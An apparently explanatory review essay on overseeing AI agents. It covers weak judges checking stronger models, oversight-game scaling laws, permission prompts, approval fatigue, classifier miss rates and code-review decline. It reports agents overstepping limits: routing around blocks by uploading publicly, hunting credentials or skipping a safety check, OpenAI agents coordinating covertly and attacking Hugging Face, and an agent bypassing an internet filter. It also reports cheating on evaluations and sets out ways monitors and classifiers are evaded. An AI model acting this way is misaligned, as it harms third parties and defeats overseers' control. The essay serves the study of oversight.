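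A weak judge could oversee a strong agent if judging were much easier than doing the work, as it clearly is for some tasks. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those two factors takes longer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from gaps in factual knowledge and in aesthetic judgement. Researchers can measure computational and factual gaps against correct answers, but aesthetic quality has no objective measure.

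Judging an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that this can happen when a question has many correct answers. Its example uses graphs, which are sets of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. It is easy to produce two graphs with different structures by giving one an extra line, but it can be much harder to tell whether two large graphs chosen by someone else have the same structure.

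Oversight of an agent can resemble the graph problem. A billing program can be written in many ways, and an agent that wanted to hide a fault would need to find only one version in which the judge missed it. The judge has to be able to find the fault in whichever version the agent submits.

*Hard2Verify* tested the gap directly by having three models judge their own solutions. Each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a judge need not be as strong as the model it checks. However, this comparison is an easy test. On average, 58% of the steps in the benchmark were correct, so a judge that approved every step would be right 58% of the time. A judge can beat that by catching a few errors and rejecting even fewer correct steps. A developer needs the stricter test of whether the errors that remain are rare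 enough.

A judge can help choose between outputs even when there is no exact test. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that the gap in difficulty between writing and judging is especially large in creative work, because the writer has to find something both good and new. It also acknowledges that selecting outputs with an approximate judge raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any particular output is right.

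### Scoring the gap between overseer and agent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to express an overseer's chance of success as a function of how far behind the agent it is. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer has rating G in a game and the attacker has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

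Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

The researchers gave each model one rating as overseer and another as attacker, then compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model understands the game, rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again once the model plays perfectly, as is possible in noughts and crosses. A simple counting game followed this pattern. They then tested four oversight games.

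| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Both improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
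| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, attackers hardly change | 9.4% |

The last column comes from curves fitted to the game results and was not measured directly. The figure for debate is the highest, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. In every game, the estimated chance of success generally fell as the gap widened.

The estimates assume *nested oversight*, in which a trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game. Suppose also that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an attacker of equal general ability. Direct oversight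 then succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each stage succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four stages, the overall chance falls to 52%.

If the game gives the overseer no advantage at equal ability, two-stage oversight through an intermediate model succeeds 6% of the time, compared with 9% for direct oversight. Nested oversight therefore depends on finding tasks that already favour the overseer.

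Backdoor Code is the game most like checking a coding agent, and the one where greater ability helped attackers more than overseers. But stronger attackers won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked as intended. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker ones. Engels and colleagues warn that the backdoors were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. In all four games, models acted as attackers because a prompt told them to, so their behavior may be a poor guide to that of an agent that has learned to evade checks in training.

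### What else differs between weak and strong models

Comparisons of this kind need a measure of capability, and cheating can distort it. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR's figure was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR said that none of the three figures was robust.

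A chart of cheating against capability could therefore put the same model at points more than 20-fold apart. Counting successful cheating as success also raises a model's apparent capability. The chart could then show cheating rising with capability even if cheating were unrelated to how well models work honestly.

Models also differ in their training. Pan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by changing one feature of the agent at a time, but their agents were tiny by current standards. Zhou and colleagues compared models from several developers and generations, so a stronger model in their study might also have had different training data or a different writing style. On ImpossibleBench, models from different developers tended to cheat in different ways, which differences in capability alone cannot explain.

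Researchers also tend to choose tasks they can grade. Zhou and colleagues used only problems with known answers. Pandit and colleagues went beyond such problems, but needed over 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions. Neither study can show how judges perform on work that no person can grade. A model's written reasoning might help there, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that this reasoning was less monitorable in GPT-6 Astra.

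### Whether patching can keep up

One view is that developers who patch each exploit as they find it will eventually fall behind. An agent with more tools and longer tasks has more possible sequences of actions, and a stronger agent searches them better. Each patch closes only one of many routes. The agent also has more information to learn from, because it can use the score of every attempt, while the checker learns what people want from a limited supply of human judgements.

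The traffic experiments support the first part of this argument, since both finer control and larger networks led to worse results under a fixed proxy. But four of the nine proxies caused no such loss as networks grew. In one version of *River Raid*, where the proxy rewarded staying alive and not shooting, larger networks generally survived longer and so earned more true reward. None of these studies followed a checker through repeated rounds of patching, so they can't show how soon patching would fail. They give some support to narrowing the agent's actions, since coarser controls protected the true reward while barely lowering the proxy reward. Farquhar and colleagues' rule that no step should be larger than the overseer can evaluate has a similar aim.

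The imbalance in information is clear in the two studies of judges. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem from each model, about 4.3 million in all, and graded them automatically. Marking the same number of proofs, at two and a half hours each, would take more than ten million hours. However, a checker doesn't need new human judgements for every failure. People already agree that an agent should not break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so a checker that misses such a break-in lacks access or attention more than knowledge of what people want.

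The usual reply is that checkers also benefit from greater capability. In three of the four oversight games, greater general ability helped the overseer more than the attacker. The exception was code, where agents now do much of their work. The levelling-off on hard mathematics problems also suggests that a better judge may help least where the developer needs it most. A judge strong enough to help is also a capable model that somebody has to check, a problem nested oversight is meant to address.

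The other reply is that judging work is easier than producing it. This is well founded for a proof checker, whose rules stay the same however strong the prover becomes. For a judge that reads the work and forms an opinion, whether judging is easier depends on the task, and the evidence from *Hard2Verify* is too weak to rely on.

### Checking contracts instead of changes

People could also review the decisions and contracts behind a program instead of judging every change, as Gholinejad (2026) proposes in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*. A contract records what one part of a program must provide to another, for example that the billing code reports amounts in cents. People would approve these short records, and automatic gates would check every change against them.

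Gholinejad supports this with a model of how errors escape review. An agent makes *r* changes a day and relies on *k* recorded facts for each one. Each fact has a chance *s* of being out of date. People can review *c* changes a day and catch a change that rests on an outdated fact with probability *d*. The number that escape each day is

r × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] × [1 − d × min(1, c/r)].

Suppose each change relies on five facts and 5% of facts are out of date. A change is affected if it relies on at least one outdated fact. People can review 100 changes a day and catch 80% of the affected ones they review. At 100 changes a day, about 4.5 affected changes go uncaught. At 1,000 a day, about 208 do, which is 46 times as many. A gate that checked all 1,000 changes and caught 90% of the affected ones would miss about 23. An affected change isn't always wrong, since an outdated fact may still be true.

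The figures in this example are assumptions, and Gholinejad reports no measured effect of the proposed system, OSTEON. The paper does measure how closely written instructions match the code they describe. Of 452 popular public repositories, 49% contained an instruction file for coding agents. In the median file that named locations in the repository, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist, depending on the counting method. Some of the missing locations may be files that the software creates later. Instruction files left unchanged through more code updates did not have more missing locations, which is evidence against a steady decline in accuracy as the code changes.

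The proposal saves effort only if contracts change much less often than code. Gholinejad expects most decisions to change that rarely but acknowledges that warnings about outdated records may increase with the number of changes. If people have to deal with each warning, the review burden returns. Like any specification, contracts also cover only what somebody thought to write down.

The gates themselves may weaken as agents improve. A program can test whether an amount is in cents, and a stronger agent can't change the result by arguing. Many decisions are harder to test, such as a rule against retrying a failed payment when the retry would annoy the customer. In the first version of OSTEON, scripts look for outdated records, but the agent itself does the review against the records. Gholinejad leaves open whether this review still works when a more capable agent argues persuasively for its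 own change, and says the claim for the gates fails if detection falls as capability rises. Zhou and colleagues found that detection did fall in this way among judges of mathematics answers, but neither study tested judges that had a short, approved contract to compare the work with.

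## Records of agents in use

Contracts, permission rules and AI judges all leave some decisions to a person. Laboratory tests rarely show how people make those decisions at work, where they are busy and nearly every request is harmless. Records from companies that build or use agents are better evidence of this, and they also include cases where an agent did something its developers had meant to prevent. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's reports on its own product.

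### People who approve almost everything

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running most commands or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

Neither figure proves that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, though they may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because the plan is unsafe.

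An experiment gives more direct evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not what the vendor was measuring. They refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, a model that judges each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

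| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If a person had also reviewed the commands that the classifier allowed, the number of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the dangerous commands that it missed.

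Developers know their own code better than the testers did and have more to lose, so they may do better than 13.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue and probably applies more generally than the 13.6% figure.

Many users avoid some or all permission requests. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests bypassed.

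Experienced users more often let agents act without approving each step, but they also interrupt more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening.

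That may be right, but people can interrupt an agent for reasons other than checking its safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing harm.

The same research examined almost a million tool calls made by other companies' agents through Anthropic's programming interface. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, which are harder to judge. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see any later review in customers' own systems.

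### Asking less often

Asking users for permission less often can reduce approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. Claude needed permission only to act outside the sandbox.

Someone who used to see 50 requests in a day would now see eight, and might read them more carefully. But Anthropic's figure measures only interruptions, so it doesn't show whether the remaining decisions improved. The protection depends on restricting both file and network access. An agent that can reach any address can send out the files it is allowed to read, and one that can write anywhere may be able to remove the network restriction.

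A classifier can replace the person and still judge each risky action. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A more capable classifier might read such requests better, but sometimes the request is ambiguous and the only safe course is to ask.

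The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. This partly answers Gholinejad's worry that a capable agent could argue persuasively for its own changes. But the classifier also doesn't receive the results of earlier calls. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

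When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without circumventing the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. This limits how long an agent can search for an action that the classifier wrongly allows, but three attempts can be enough to find one. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, the agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. Repeating the same action would probably get the same result, so the main risk is that the agent tries different actions.

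Anthropic's two articles compare the classifier with different kinds of reviewers, so their differing conclusions can both be true. The engineering article calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The later article says it matched or beat manual review on every measure, but the comparison there is with typical users, who approve nearly everything.

The later article also compares manual approval with the classifier in actual use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. A model graded the harm, and the comparison covers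 only accounts that had agreed to share data.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of them, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks Anthropic had not seen, which suggests the changes did more than patch the known examples. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the classifier would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams.

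### When the first route is closed

The tests of permission checks mostly left out how an agent responds when an obstacle blocks ordinary work, but Anthropic's records contain some real examples. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent that couldn't log in started searching files for other credentials. In a third, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with a setting that skipped the check.

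None of these examples involved an attacker. The agents were pursuing their assigned tasks, and an obstacle made another route more attractive. This kind of pressure could produce displacement, although in the first two cases the obstacle was an ordinary fault, not a check on behaviour. The classifier stopped the public upload, and Anthropic says it is designed to block the other two actions. Anthropic chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often agents look for another route or how often they find one.

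### Predicting what a user would allow

A classifier can also be trained to learn each user's preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people what data they would let a personal assistant share in imagined situations, then built a model that predicted a person's answers from that person's earlier decisions and the answers of similar people.

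The model was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it answered only the cases it was most confident about. Without earlier decisions from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%. Including the person's decisions on one to four requests raised accuracy by 10.8%.

These error rates matter more when a task needs several decisions. If errors are independent, a model that is 85.1% accurate gets ten decisions in a row right only 20% of the time. A model that is 94.4% accurate does so 56% of the time. A system could ask the user about uncertain cases, but that would bring back some of the interruptions.

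A harder problem is that even perfect predictions would repeat people's mistakes. The model predicts what people would choose, and Wu and colleagues found that participants often allowed too much or too little. The study covered only access to data, and people answering questions about an imaginary assistant may behave differently when a request interrupts their work.

### Where the checking goes

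In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to do their own work while judging the agent's plan, its tools and the possible consequences of each action. The more the agent does, the less practice users get at the work themselves, and the less prepared they are to intervene when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this concern about automation in 1983.

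The decline in the testers' performance during a session supports the part of this argument about attention, but it can't show whether people lose skills over months or years. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin provide more direct evidence on that question. They found that using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' understanding and ability to read and debug code. But those developers were learning something new, and experienced developers may lose their skills more slowly.

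Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' reactions, every dangerous action a tired user approves could count as an example of good behaviour. Users' approval would then be a poor reward signal for training as well as a poor safeguard. They recommend adding pauses that make people think at important moments, rotating the people who check, and giving them practice at the underlying work.

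Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that when people stop watching each step, the software around the agent has to take over the checking. It has to set permissions, keep records, stop the agent at the right moment, test its results and help repair mistakes. If it only keeps a record, the user still has to find any mistake, and by then it may be too late to undo it. For example, a developer can restore an old version of a file but can't make people forget a message they have read.

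They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and counted how many clearly described each function.

| Function | Documents that describe it clearly |
|---|---|
| Controlling the agent's access to tools | 40 |
| Recording what the agent does | 37 |
| Deciding when a check should interrupt it | 6 |
| Having something independent judge the result | 4 |
| Recovering from mistakes | 2 |
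| Letting affected people challenge an action | 1 |

Companies may have controls they don't describe publicly, so the low numbers aren't proof that these controls are missing. Shi and DiFranzo also favoured technically detailed documents, which makes the gaps more notable but means that the sample doesn't represent the whole field. The lack of public information is itself a problem for outsiders who want to know whether an agent's actions can be checked.

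### A company that doubled its output

Records from one software company show this shift in checking. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

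By the end, active developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025 (44.3 against 21.2, among the 564 developers with enough data). AI accounted for only part of that increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the company, the main estimate was that AI led developers to write 1.46 times as many pull requests.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times because there were also more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The table, which combines these percentages with the growth in volume, is approximate because the figures may not all start from the same months.

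| Pull requests | For every 100 at the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed automatically | 19 | 260 |

People were therefore reviewing more code than before, but the amount of code that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment.

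Over the same period, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues treat these rates as roughly flat and take them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The rates are reasonable evidence about faults that people quickly notice and undo, but they can't show that review still works as well as it did.

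An invented example shows why. Of 1,000 proposed code changes, 50 are faulty. Careful reviewers reject 30 of the faulty ones, and people later notice and reverse 10 of the remaining 20. Less careful reviewers might reject only 10. If people also read less of the code afterwards, they might notice only 10 of the remaining 40.

| | Careful review | Less careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 970 | 990 |
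| Faulty changes later reversed | 10 | 10 |
| Faulty changes nobody notices | 10 | 30 |

The merge rate rises from 97% to 99% and the reversal rate stays at about 1%, although three times as many faults remain. One such fault could be a program that passes its tests by recognising the test inputs. As He and colleagues point out, the merge rate is not very informative once the review has changed, and their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

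Some of their evidence suggests that people still took AI-written code seriously. When they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. In contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, perhaps because they were smaller and more focused. It also found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied tended to attract more comments than people's.

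The company had few restrictions on its use of AI and many new projects, so its increase in output may be unusually large. But reviewers elsewhere face similar pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

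Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing the people responsible for code instead of the code itself. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of work and ask them to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development that depended on it would stop until they could. This would test whether people understand what they approve, and because auditors would examine only a sample, it could handle a large volume of code. Nobody has yet shown how well it works, and even people who understand a program's design could miss a harmful line.

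### Limits that failed

Serious incidents can happen when checks miss something. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's independent investigation, published in August, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

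The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company found that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, and then moved to contain them.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. The pressure to score well had led them to investigate the scoring program, and they did so in another company's systems, which were never meant to be part of the test.

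OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run. Its later account, *Path to Astra*, says the large run restarted on 28 August.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past another limit, a filter on internet access, and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to a Press Trust of India report that cited OpenAI. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

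The two news agencies' different explanations show how hard it is to study an incident from the developer's announcements alone. In the Hugging Face case, METR could examine the agents' behaviour and reasoning for itself. Without that kind of access, outsiders can't easily tell which limit failed first or whether the developer's changes address the cause.

### Limits that were never in place

A test can also go wrong because the developer set up the intended limit incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported on 30 July that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

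These breaches show that a developer has to check the limits on an agent as well as the agent itself, since an agent that attacks whatever it can reach will behave the same way whether its targets are simulated or real. They provide little evidence about whether a correctly configured sandbox would have held. In August, Anthropic said it had halted external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September.

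Calculating a failure rate requires the number of tests that went as planned as well as the number of incidents. Three breaches in 100 tests would suggest a very different problem from three in 100,000. Even then, the rate would include only the breaches that somebody found.

### Instructions without a gate

Some limits exist only as instructions to the agent. The long-horizon model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use in July was found, during that use, to have posted publicly despite instructions not to. An instruction leaves the forbidden action available, so a model that follows its instructions in thousands of short tests may still break one during a longer task. The monitoring that OpenAI then added prevents such an action only if it can block it beforehand.

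Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September OpenAI shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Developers gave the more capable agents in these incidents longer tasks, more tools and, in the security tests, explicit practice at breaking into systems, so the incidents alone can't establish whether greater capability makes agents harder to contain. Telling these causes apart would require running an older model on the same tasks, with the same tools and limits.
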